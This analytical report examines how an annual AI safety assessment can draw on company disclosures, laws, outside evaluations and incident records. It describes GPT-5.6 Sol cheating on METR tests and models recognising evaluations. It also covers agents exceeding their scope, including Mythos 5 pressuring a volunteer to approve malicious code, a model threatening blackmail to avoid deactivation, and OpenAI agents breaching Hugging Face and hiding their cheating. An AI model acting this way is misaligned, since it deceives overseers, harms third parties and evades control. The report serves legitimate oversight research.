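A later study, the non-profit Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts*, focuses more narrowly on what happens after release. In it, Jacob Pratt and Albert Tanjaya examine how 13 providers share information on usage, support research into social effects and report incidents. They reviewed more than 150 papers, articles, websites and reports, according to AIhub's *Report on foundation model impacts released* (2026). An assessment team would have to repeat much of that review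 for each edition, since companies do not publish this information in one place or in a common format.

### AI-assisted research inside companies

Company figures are hardest to interpret when they concern the use of AI to develop AI, because almost all the evidence comes from the developers. The subject matters to an annual assessment because, if AI speeds up AI research, every capability figure will go out of date sooner. Experts at a July 2025 workshop disagreed about how likely a dramatic acceleration was, but CSET's *When AI Builds AI*, which reports their conclusions, describes increasingly automated research as a potential source of major strategic surprise. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, argues that public benchmarks cannot reveal how much AI speeds up AI development, so direct evidence has to come from inside the companies.

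In September 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development. Anthropic used a scale from the research organisation Epoch AI that runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (full autonomy). At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4, or "leads", it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. More than 90% of the work measured in August was at AL3 or AL4, and none was at AL5. To produce these figures, Anthropic reviewed internal records, including Slack messages, and had its own models rate the work.

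A model that rates records of finished work may give Claude too much credit if it misses a conversation in which a researcher had the decisive idea, or too little if nobody wrote down Claude's help. If Anthropic used a different model as rater in later months, part of the increase could come from that change. Having people outside the company rate a sample of the records would help settle these questions. Accounts also differ on the starting point. Mint gives less than 1% in February, while The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, a Reuters story, gives 1% in March.

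Other companies count different things. Google puts the AI-generated share of its new code at 75%. In its June post, Anthropic reported that Claude wrote over 80% of the code the company merged into its main software in May. A model can write most of the code at a company where people still decide what to build and which experiments to run. Comparing Google's 75% with Anthropic's 26% or 80% doesn't show which company is ahead.

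A share of work is not a measure of speed either. If AI makes a share p of the work s times faster and the rest takes as long as before, the whole becomes faster by this factor:

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

If Claude finished its 26% of the work instantly, the speed-up would be 1 / 0.74, or about 1.35. The real figure could be higher, because Claude also helps with most of the remaining work, or lower, if staff use the saved time to check its output. The figure also depends on how the index weights tasks, since a hundred small repairs may matter less than one change to the training method.

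Staff estimates have other problems. METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report on automated research and concluded that the evidence did not adequately support the company's case. The reviewers thought the report's staff survey provided little information about the overall risk because of its small sample, framing and coarse questions. They also objected that the company had paid too little attention to research speeding up substantially before full automation. People often misjudge their own productivity, too. In a 2025 METR trial, experienced programmers believed that AI tools had made them about 20% faster, but they had taken 19% longer.

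That review appeared in May. It covered models only up to Claude Opus 4.6, according to a note in METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. By May, Anthropic already had a more capable model, Claude Mythos Preview.

The fullest evidence so far came in November 2026 from METR's 11-week investigation, for which Anthropic provided internal data and interviews. Scores on Anthropic's version of a general capability index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI and was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused it. Staff who used the most capable internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive. Some of the difference between 12 and 1.9 probably reflects the error programmers made in 2025. The two numbers also measure different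 things, because researchers who finish their own tasks faster may still have to wait for an experiment to run.

In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger thezvi notes that Anthropic put the speed-up at about 1.7 in a recent system card. He adds that with only the released models, one could still argue that progress had jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise kept its old pace. Including the unreleased models made that reading much harder to defend. An assessor who saw only public evidence could reasonably have reached the wrong conclusion.

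Readers cannot check METR's reasoning in full, however. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence the investigators had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The investigators could still share their main conclusions about risk, and they could say that redactions had been made and whether findings depended on them. They also published a table of the important evidence they could and could not discuss.

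An assessor can conclude that Anthropic's staff delegate far more work to AI than they did at the start of 2026, because the company's index and METR's interviews both show this. An assessor can also reasonably report that progress at Anthropic has roughly doubled in speed, provided the interval and the redactions appear alongside the estimate. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that OpenAI published similar but less alarming evidence in November, but evidence from two companies that use different measures does not establish how fast the rest of the industry is moving. Extending the rise from 1% to 26% in a straight line towards 100% would be unsafe, because the remaining tasks are probably the hardest to delegate.

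### Why companies keep evidence back

Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defends the redactions in a post that ETV Bharat reproduces. He argues that an exact account of what drives the speed-up would be commercially sensitive and would also risk giving other developers "a roadmap" for going faster. The second reason concerns safety as well as profit, because helping others go faster would add to any danger from rapid progress. McCandlish accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check.

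This is a strong argument for withholding methods. It is weaker for withholding other information an assessor would want, such as the number of people who answered a survey or the wording of its questions, because a competitor would learn little from either. For results that fall in between, a company could release ranges, or publish the details after a year, when they would be less useful to a rival. Outsiders cannot judge whether Anthropic's redactions were justified without seeing the redacted material. METR found some of the redactions hard even to describe without revealing what they covered.

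Security gives companies another reason for secrecy. A precise account of how someone bypassed a safeguard can help the next attacker, and details of how a company protects its models could help someone steal them. Here too, the case for secrecy depends on the kind of information. A developer can publish how many failures occurred, how severe they were and how long each went unnoticed, without explaining how to repeat them. It can usually say more once it has fixed a weakness.

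Disclosing training data also creates legal risk. Wan and colleagues note that Anthropic settled one copyright case for $1.5 billion. A company that lists the books, websites and archives behind its model may give future claimants evidence. This risk explains the secrecy about training data better than competition does, but it is a poor reason for the public to accept that secrecy, since the people whose work a company used have an obvious interest in knowing. Anthropic's stock market flotation in November 2026 may increase the pressure both to be accurate and to say less, because shareholders can sue a listed company over misleading claims.

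IBM's score of 95 suggests that a company can disclose a great deal and stay in business. The same may not be true of frontier developers, whose rivals would gain more from what they revealed. Wan and colleagues scored five members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, and all five ranked in the middle of the index. The researchers' explanation is that large companies want to avoid a very low rank but gain little from a high one. If so, voluntary disclosure will probably stay near its current level unless customers or governments ask for more.

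### What the law now requires

California, New York and Illinois have passed frontier AI laws focused on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). The European Union's AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since August 2025. An assessor needs to separate what companies must publish under these laws from what they report only to officials, because an international report can't cite a confidential filing.

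| Law | Developers must publish | Developers must give to officials |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 (since January 2026) | A safety framework; a report with each new frontier model | Critical safety incidents, within 15 days; regular summaries of risk assessments on internal use |
| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | A safety framework; reports on models | Critical safety incidents, within 72 hours |
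| Illinois, SB 315 (from January 2027) | Much the same as in California | Much the same as in California |
| EU AI Act and code of practice | A summary of training content; under the code, summaries of safety documents where needed to assess or reduce serious risks | Technical documentation on request; serious incidents; under the code, a full report on each of the most capable models |

The state laws apply fully only to large developers. In New York, that means companies with annual revenue above $500 million, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*. Fines there can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, small sums for a company of that size. Illinois also requires independent audits of whether companies comply. *United States*, a summary by Tam, a lawyer at Baker McKenzie, dates the first audits to 2028. An audit could establish whether a company followed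 its own framework, but a company with a weak framework could still pass.

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment paper, presents SB 53 as a partial answer to the evidence dilemma. The law relies on companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence for it, but gives officials some power to check their claims. Over time, this should give governments a better basis for tightening or loosening the rules. Ziosi and colleagues think California still needs to strengthen its capacity for evaluation and ensure it gets enough information on serious incidents.

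An international assessment will get less from SB 53 than California does. The summaries on internal use, which are directly relevant to AI-assisted research, go to the state's Office of Emergency Services and are exempt from public records requests. Incident reports are also exempt, although from 2027 the office must publish a yearly summary of them without names. In the documents they do publish, companies may redact trade secrets and details that affect security, but they must describe what they removed and why, as far as they can without revealing it. Those descriptions are worth collecting because they would show an assessor which subjects companies regularly withhold.

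European law has a similar division. Under the code of practice, companies give their fullest account of a model's risks to the EU's AI Office, whose staff have a duty of confidentiality. The code is voluntary, but a company that does not sign must show by other means that it complies with the Act. Signatories scored slightly higher than other companies in the 2025 index, mostly because they published more about topics such as usage policies. The code may have caused this difference, or more open companies may have been more willing to sign.

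Some of these rules may not last. Federal safeguards in the United States remain largely voluntary, and several competing bills are before Congress. Anthropic has circulated a draft bill that would require public reports on new models and regular reviews by registered evaluators, and would override some state laws on risk disclosure and incident reporting, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). A single national standard could make reports easier for assessors to compare, but assessors would lose any information that only a state had required.

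On 18 November 2026, California released proposals that would go further and include independent monitors inside AI laboratories, according to Hashim and colleagues. A monitor could look at work records and unreleased models instead of relying on the company's summary of them. An annual assessment would benefit only if the monitors could publish some of what they found, so the rules on redaction would matter as much as the access.

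## Tests by outside evaluators

California's monitors would be new, but companies have let outsiders test frontier models for several years. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that is also part of the Safety Report's secretariat, has tracked AI's cyberattack abilities since 2023. METR, the non-profit that investigated Anthropic, focuses on testing models on long software tasks and AI research. Companies have mostly given access voluntarily, so what an evaluator can find out depends on what the developer agrees to provide.

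In November 2024, the UK institute and its American counterpart ran their first joint pre-release test, on an updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The model completed 90% of the non-expert cyber tasks and 36% of those at apprentice level, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic model subject of first joint evaluation*. In April 2026, the UK institute reported a 73% success rate for Claude Mythos Preview on expert-level tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. Evaluators therefore have to keep writing harder tests.

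### Access and the right to publish

An outside evaluator's access may range from an ordinary customer account to working in the company's office. Evaluators with more access usually face more limits on what they can publish.

| Access | What an evaluator can learn | Who sets the terms | What the evaluator may publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public interface | How the released model performs with safeguards on | The company, as for any customer | Anything that depends only on public information |
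| Pre-release version | Capabilities and refusals before the public has the model | The company and the evaluator, by voluntary agreement | Results, often after the company has reviewed them |
| Safeguards off, written reasoning visible | What the model can do at its most capable, and whether it reasons about cheating | The company, usually under a confidentiality agreement | Results after review; the company may be able to block some conclusions |
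| Internal records, unreleased models, staff interviews | Speed of progress, failures in internal use, gaps in the company's own risk reports | The company and the evaluator, case by case | Conclusions, with redactions |
| Team inside the company | Day-to-day safety practice, if the scope includes it | The company, after negotiation | Varies from free publication with redactions to publication only with approval |

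In June 2026, METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before release. OpenAI provided the final version, a "railfree" version, and the model's raw chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. METR worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the published account. Both sides understood informally that these staff would check only for confidential material, and METR reports that it changed no conclusions because of their review. OpenAI still had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information, so METR advises readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight. METR had accepted the same kind of review for an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max.

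Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* describes a stricter contract, which can stop an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent. An assessor who collects published evaluations can't tell how many unfavourable findings stayed private, so a run of reassuring results deserves some caution.

Evaluators can learn things from internal records that they cannot learn by testing a finished model. For its investigation at Anthropic, METR used the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, interviewed about 15 employees and took no payment, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR's main estimate was that capability scores had been growing 1.9 times as fast as before, but other reasonable choices of analysis gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. The estimate fell to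 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that the capability index also measures tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the real improvement. An annual assessment that quotes the 1.9 estimate should also quote the 1.4.

Evaluators with this access can also compare what a company publishes with what it keeps private. In August 2026, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research significantly, but not yet by a factor of two. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version of the same report gave a central estimate just below two and described a higher true figure as plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version. The public wording was defensible, but most readers would have assumed the speedup was further below two. In its *Review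 of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but also thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

### A simulated network attack

The UK's AI Security Institute built a simulated corporate network called "The Last Ones" to test whether a model can carry out a whole cyberattack, not just single steps. The attack takes 32 steps, from reconnaissance to control of the entire network, and the institute estimates that a person would need 20 hours to complete it. In *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* (April 2026), the institute reported that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model,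 Claude Opus 4.6.

The institute allowed up to 100 million tokens per attempt (tokens are the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes). Performance was still rising at that limit, so an attacker who used more tokens might do better. The exercise was otherwise easier than a real attack, because the model started with access to the network, faced no active defenders or defensive tools, and was not penalized for actions that would normally set off an alarm. The institute concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended systems on its own, but the institute could not say whether well-defended ones were at risk.

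In May, the AI Security Institute tested a newer version of the same model, which finished "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10 attempts. GPT-5.5 finished it in 3 of 10. The newer version also completed a second simulated network, "Cooling Tower", in 3 of 10 attempts, where the April version had failed. The institute warns in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* that later versions of one model can noticeably change an estimate of what frontier models can do. A citation should therefore include the date of the test as well as the model's name.

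The rise from three to six is weaker evidence of improvement than it looks. If two versions were equally good and together finished 9 of 20 attempts, chance would produce a gap of at least three about 37% of the time. The 95% interval for the success rate is about 11% to 60% for the April version and 31% to 83% for the May version, using the Wilson method, which suits small samples. The success on "Cooling Tower" makes a real improvement more likely, but an annual report shouldn't include the claim that the success rate doubled in a month.

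The assessment could responsibly state that in April 2026 a frontier model took over a simulated, undefended corporate network from start to finish in 3 of 10 attempts, and that a newer version did so in 6 of 10 in May. Any summary for ministers has to keep the words "simulated" and "undefended", because without them the finding would read as a claim about real companies.

### Scoring a model that cheats

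METR calculated three time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol, depending on how it treated cheating. METR counts a model as cheating when it exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. In another, it planted code in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests. METR detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same software.

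| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

A model that cheats on a task has not shown that it can do the work, which supports the usual rule of counting the attempt as a failure. But the model might have solved the task honestly if it had not found the shortcut, so this rule may underestimate its ability. Excluding these attempts avoids both assumptions, but it removed all the data for several of the longest tasks, which is why the interval is so wide. Counting cheating attempts as successes measures something closer to the ability to get a passing mark.

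The largest figure is about 24 times the smallest. With a doubling time of four months, that difference equals about 18 months of progress, so a single scoring decision could matter more than a year of progress between editions. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* notes that the usual rule puts the model roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6. METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement.

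METR nevertheless judged that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research tasks. It relied partly on other benchmark scores that OpenAI shared and partly on the long-term trend. The judgement seems reasonable, but it is not wholly independent of the developer, and an assessment that cites it should mention this.

An annual report can cite the cheating, which METR observed directly, as evidence that tests are becoming harder to interpret. It can also quote the 11.3-hour figure, provided the scoring rule and the interval appear in the same sentence. On a chart of time horizons, the point should have a different symbol from the others or be left off.

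### The limit of the longest tasks

A time horizon depends on having tasks long enough to defeat the model. METR introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which put models such as o3 at around 110 minutes. Researchers run the model about eight times on each task, according to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, and fit a curve that gives the chance of success for a task that takes a person time t:

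P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b × log₂ t))

Here a reflects how capable the model is overall, and b how quickly its success rate falls as tasks get longer. The 50% horizon is the time at which the exponent equals zero, and the 80% horizon follows in the same way:

50% horizon = 2^(a/b)

80% horizon = 2^((a − ln 4)/b)

To estimate b, researchers need tasks on which the model often fails. If it succeeds at nearly everything, there is little data to determine the curve's downward slope, and a small change in the data can change the estimated horizon by many hours.

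In January, METR (2026) expanded its task set from 170 to 228 tasks and increased the number that take a person eight hours or more from 14 to 31. Only five take 16 hours or more, so solving one more of them would raise a model's success rate on those tasks by 20 percentage points. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* labels all measurements above 16 hours unreliable with the current tasks.

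The UK institute has the same difficulty with its set of cyber tasks, only six of which take eight hours or more. Even with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task, Claude Mythos Preview completed all six on every attempt. Without the limit, success rates are so high that the institute cannot calculate a time horizon. It keeps the limit so that models can be compared over time, and accepts that the results understate what the models can do.

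For a model above the limit, an annual report can responsibly give the result as "more than 16 hours" and explain that METR lacks the tasks to measure further. It should not plot these results as a flat line, which would make the limit of the tests look like a slowdown in AI.

Using the 80% horizon would give writers more time. Bengio and colleagues give figures in the 2026 edition that put the 50% horizon at about five times the 80% horizon. If that ratio held, the 50% horizon would be about 80 hours by the time the 80% horizon reached 16 hours. With a four-month doubling time, the 80% horizon would stay within the measurable range for about nine months longer than the 50% horizon. The ratio may change between models, though, and the switch would only postpone the need for longer tasks.

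### Why tests differ from use

Even a well-designed test leaves an evaluation gap between test results and behaviour in use, because customers connect a model to other software, give it vague instructions and leave it running for days. Alex Mallen of the non-profit Redwood Research told NPR that it is very difficult to ensure results carry over to untested settings (*This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, 2026). In the same article, Anka Reuel, a doctoral researcher at Stanford, said that uncertainty grows as evaluators move from a single model to a system, and then to several agents working together.

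In 2026, OpenAI staff using a model built for long-running tasks saw new kinds of failure that the company's existing pre-release tests had missed. The company paused access and used the failures to write new tests, according to its *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026). An outside evaluator with access to only the finished model, and for only a few weeks, could easily have missed these failures too.

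Models that recognise tests add a further problem. Suppose a model misbehaves in 5% of the tasks it takes to be real, and never in those it recognises as tests. If it recognises 80% of an evaluator's tests, the evaluator will see misbehaviour in only 1% of them. In general:

observed rate = (1 − share of tests recognised) × rate when the model believes the task is real

An evaluator who knew the share could correct for it. Researchers can look for signs of recognition in a model's written reasoning, which is one reason to insist on access to it. But a model might recognise a test without writing anything about it. METR reported that GPT-5.6 Sol showed substantial awareness of its situation and reasoned about the evaluation environment, but gave no rate to use in the formula.

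Whether a model recognises that it is being tested matters less when it demonstrates an ability. Claude Mythos Preview completed the 32 steps, even if it had worked out that the network was a simulation. Failures are harder to interpret, because a model might hold back, and good behaviour is the hardest to interpret. An annual report can therefore rely more on what a model did than on what it did not do, at least for recent models.

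GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved fairly openly, and OpenAI found and reported some of it. METR took this as a sign that the company would also catch something worse. If a later model misbehaved much less, it might be safer, or it might have learned to avoid detection. METR argues that evaluators could not determine which from any ordinary pre-release test, because they would need deep access to the company's internal systems.

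In August 2026, the UK institute published results from a test in which it turned off the developers' cyber safeguards and allowed internet access. In 122 runs with seven models, it found 19 actions outside the test's intended scope, which occurred in 10 of the runs. Two of the actions came from a single run of GPT-5.6 Sol and the other 17 from Anthropic's Mythos 5, according to Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*. In one case, Mythos 5 created false identities and pressed a volunteer on a real software project to approve malicious code, but the volunteer refused.

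The figure of 10 in 122 is not a reliable measure of how often AI agents misbehave, because the institute had removed safeguards that ordinary customers cannot remove and some of its instructions contained mistakes. OpenAI objected that the conditions did not reflect ordinary use. But faulty instructions don't explain every case, since some agents exceeded their instructions even where they could have finished the task as intended. The institute had no purpose-built monitoring during the test and learned of the problem from unusual network traffic.

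Alarming results can mislead as well. In May 2025, Anthropic published a test in which its model threatened to reveal an affair to avoid deactivation, after researchers had closed off its other options. Two months later, the UK institute criticised such tests in a report for relying on anecdotes and lacking control conditions, as Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* recounts. Researchers who run the tests reply that they want to find out what a model might do under pressure, and do not claim that it will do so in practice. That defence is fair, but an annual assessment that includes such a result also has to describe the pressure the model was under.

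### Results without names

Evaluators can sometimes publish private findings if they don't name the models they tested. The UK institute's Frontier AI Trends Report, for example, combines results from many models into trends. A government can learn from such a report that a capability is growing quickly, and companies have less reason to object because the report doesn't make any product look worse than a rival's.

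For METR's first Frontier Risk Report, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let it test internal models and review private evidence. METR gave each company a private report and then published a joint one. The companies could decide which non-public evidence to disclose, but had no editorial control. In its later investigation of Anthropic, METR used codenames such as "Model 2" and "Model 3", which differ from the company's internal names, according to The Indian Express. Codenames let readers follow one model through the whole analysis, which they can't do when results are combined into a single trend.

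Without the models' names, readers cannot compare a result with the developer's system card or repeat the test once the model is on sale. They also can't tell whether a trend comes from the whole industry or from one company far ahead of the rest. An assessment team might also count the same model twice, once in a combined trend and again in a system card.

Publishers can reduce some of these losses. In its work on cyber time horizons, the UK institute recalculated the doubling time leaving out one model at a time. The result stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months, so no single model determined the trend. A publisher could report such a range without naming the models. Evaluators could also agree with companies to reveal the names after the models' general release. An annual assessment would then get the trend first and the details in time for the next edition.

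### Evaluators inside the companies

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to place independent evaluators inside the company with access comparable to employees'. Sam Altman of OpenAI said his company would do the same. Reuters reported that as late as 5 October both companies were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. Anthropic said this did not describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it did not seek approval over the full text of reports.

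Ten days later, Anthropic announced that METR had started work on these terms. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have company equipment, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They can't access customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can require redactions in narrow categories. METR may publicly object to a redaction as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted content. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* explains that the six work apart from METR colleagues who have other projects with Anthropic.

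Other evaluators at Anthropic have weaker rights. The company plans three levels of access, and evaluators at the lowest level need approval to publish. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological threats, is at that level while it reviews the part of the August risk report on chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) also lists the consultancy Accenture. Accenture already had a business partnership with Anthropic, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*.

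OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November, all for pilots with a limited scope.

| Evaluator at OpenAI | Task | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether anyone would notice; six people for four months | Two reports, with redactions |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training by trial and reward) | Terms not announced in detail |
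| Transluce | Quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests; six weeks | Nothing on models used only internally |
| Goodfire | Analysis of models' internal workings during training | Some findings; mainly serves OpenAI's researchers |

OpenAI cannot ask Apollo to remove a finding just because it is unfavourable. But Apollo can publish what it learns from conversations with OpenAI staff only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it some other way. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may disclose that and explain how the lack of confirmation limits the conclusions, which at least lets readers see where evidence is missing.

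In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi argues that these pilots fall short of Altman's promise because the evaluators have no access to the company's Slack messages and can speak only to certain staff. None of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. The criticism seems right about access, although Apollo and METR will study important subjects. Staff may also be cautious about talking. According to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), OpenAI dismissed three employees in October for mishandling sensitive information, and two of them believe they were dismissed for communicating with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this.

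Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access and compares them to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs objects that banks get far larger teams, and that a team of six will spend most of its time keeping up with internal documents (Global Security Mag, *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*). Those writing an assessment should therefore check which parts of the company the team examined before they treat a lack of findings as reassuring.

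The embedded METR team does not appear to have published a report by late November. METR released an investigation of Anthropic's research speed on 5 November, but it was separate from the embedded team's work and began earlier, as McCandlish points out in his statement in ETV Bharat. It should be early enough for the next edition of the Safety Report, due in early 2027, if the writers again stop adding evidence about two months before publication. Apollo's four months at OpenAI will probably end too late for that edition, but perhaps in time for the UN Panel's report in May 2027.

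The announced terms don't appear to give either group of assessors access to the unredacted findings. The assessors will have to work from published reports unless companies and evaluators agree on a confidential briefing. A briefing could help the assessors avoid a mistake, but they could not cite it as evidence.

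## Incident records and what they reveal

The UN Panel has already had to assess a private event from published reports. Its first thematic brief, in September 2026, concerned the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face that July. Incident records are a useful addition to system cards and outside tests because an incident can expose failures that nobody designed a test to find. But the company involved usually holds the records, and it may not know for weeks that anything has happened.

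### From breach to brief

OpenAI was training and evaluating the agents on cybersecurity tasks. According to *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's web page for the brief, the agents cheated on an evaluation, tried to hide it and compromised parts of OpenAI's and Hugging Face's systems, and no human directed the individual steps. Most of the July dates below come from Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

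| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the breach ended |
|---|---|---|
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face | 0 |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the breach | 3 |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds evidence that its own agents were responsible | 7 |
| 21 July | OpenAI says so publicly | 8 |
| 26 August | OpenAI publishes a technical report; METR and Redwood Research publish theirs | 44 |
| 21 September | The UN Panel publishes its brief | 70 |

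The Panel's brief came 26 days after the reports it relied on, while the 2026 Safety Report came out two months after its evidence cut-off. Most of the 70 days passed before the Panel had much to assess. Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) recounts that in late July OpenAI promised a technical report but gave no date. The members may have finished the brief before 21 September, since they released it as world leaders arrived in New York for the General Assembly.

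A brief written in July would have been less accurate than a later one. The Decoder's early account, *New reports reveal the extent of OpenAI's loss of control*, cited press reports that three models took part and that the first escape attempts began around 9 July. In its August report, OpenAI attributed the intrusion to two models, mainly one that it used only for internal research. The Panel dates the start of the agents' activity to May. According to Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, OpenAI also revised its own early account, adding that the agents had made limited use of four accounts on outside services and clarifying that its Astra model was not involved.

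Some details still don't match. The Decoder reports that the two companies did not communicate until about 20 July, while Fortune reports that OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July as a customer worried about its own data. Both may be right if Hugging Face did not count a routine customer enquiry. This discrepancy hardly affects an assessment of risk, but the number of models and the starting date matter because they help establish which systems are capable of this and how long the agents went unnoticed.

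### What the Panel had to work from

The Panel lists its sources as disclosures by the two companies, METR's investigation and wider research. It mentions no logs, transcripts or interviews of its own, so it probably saw no primary records. Everything it knew about the event came from the companies involved or from investigators OpenAI had given access.

Two METR employees and a contractor from Redwood Research worked at OpenAI for a total of six days on the investigation reported in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* notes that METR explicitly said the review covered a specific set of questions and did not attempt a full root-cause investigation. METR states that OpenAI redacted nothing important to METR's conclusions, except where its post says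 otherwise.

OpenAI also set the period in scope, 7 to 13 July, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026). METR wrote 91 pages, mostly about that week. OpenAI's own report has 38 pages and covers the full two months in less depth, according to The Indian Express' *After OpenAI's bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*. The Panel describes events from May to July, so it depended on self-reported evidence for most of that period. Anyone who cites the Panel's brief should distinguish the week that outsiders examined from the earlier weeks.

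The investigators could not read everything even from that week, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack. Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) reports that a manual analysis would have been "completely infeasible" in the time available. The investigators noticed no specific lies in the model's analysis but were not confident that they would have detected one. Hjalmar Wijk, METR's chief scientist, told The Indian Express that the AI analysis was "very credulous" and often accepted the agents' own reasoning. These limits matter little for message counts, which ordinary software can check, but more for conclusions about why the agents acted, which depend on interpreting what they wrote.

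A commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior*, METR's post on the forum LessWrong, blamed OpenAI for the restrictive terms and asked for the kind of access that the National Transportation Safety Board has when it investigates aircraft accidents in the United States. The board can compel witnesses and records, and it usually publishes the basic facts within weeks and the probable cause a year or more later. The UN Panel has no comparable investigator. The Panel published its brief at about the stage when an aviation investigation would have a preliminary report, but no one has announced a final report.

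The brief is labelled an "advance unedited version", which in UN practice normally means that editors have not yet corrected the language and format. The Panel's public notices describe no outside review like the two rounds the Safety Report goes through. The Panel's 40 members seem to have done most of the checking. Some outside scrutiny may follow, because the Panel plans to post updated versions at the same address and list the earlier ones. UN Secretary-General António Guterres has encouraged experts from AI companies and safety institutes to engage further, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Panel Calls For Stronger Safeguards As AI Agents Advance*.

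### Findings and extrapolation

The Panel keeps its findings about 2026 apart from its discussion of future agents, but the evidence supports some of its statements about the present better than others. The first three statements in the table come from the brief, as quoted or summarised by dpa-AFX, the Paraguayan news report *El jaqueo de OpenAI a Hugging Face refleja pérdida de control* (ABC Color, 2026), and Common Dreams' *After OpenAI Cyberattack, UN Panel Warns Current Guardrails Are 'Unraveling'*. The last two come from the Panel's press release and web page.

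| The Panel's statement | What supports it |
|---|---|
| About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files | Records from the week that METR examined |
| The agents wrote that certain actions were unauthorised, took them anyway and tried to hide them | Their written reasoning, compared with the record of what they did |
| They pursued a goal that the developers had not assigned | An interpretation of the same records |
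| Current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own | Mainly wider research, since METR's review did not look for root causes |
| Stopping this incident does not show that humans will keep control of more capable agents | Reasoning about future systems |

The statement about training needs the most care. The brief explains that training can produce misaligned goals through reward hacking, where a model scores well without doing the task as intended, and reward tampering, where it interferes with the scoring. Both are plausible explanations of what the agents did. But METR wants outside experts to be able to run the models involved and analyse their training data to establish the cause, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. No outsider appears to have done this for the Hugging Face case.

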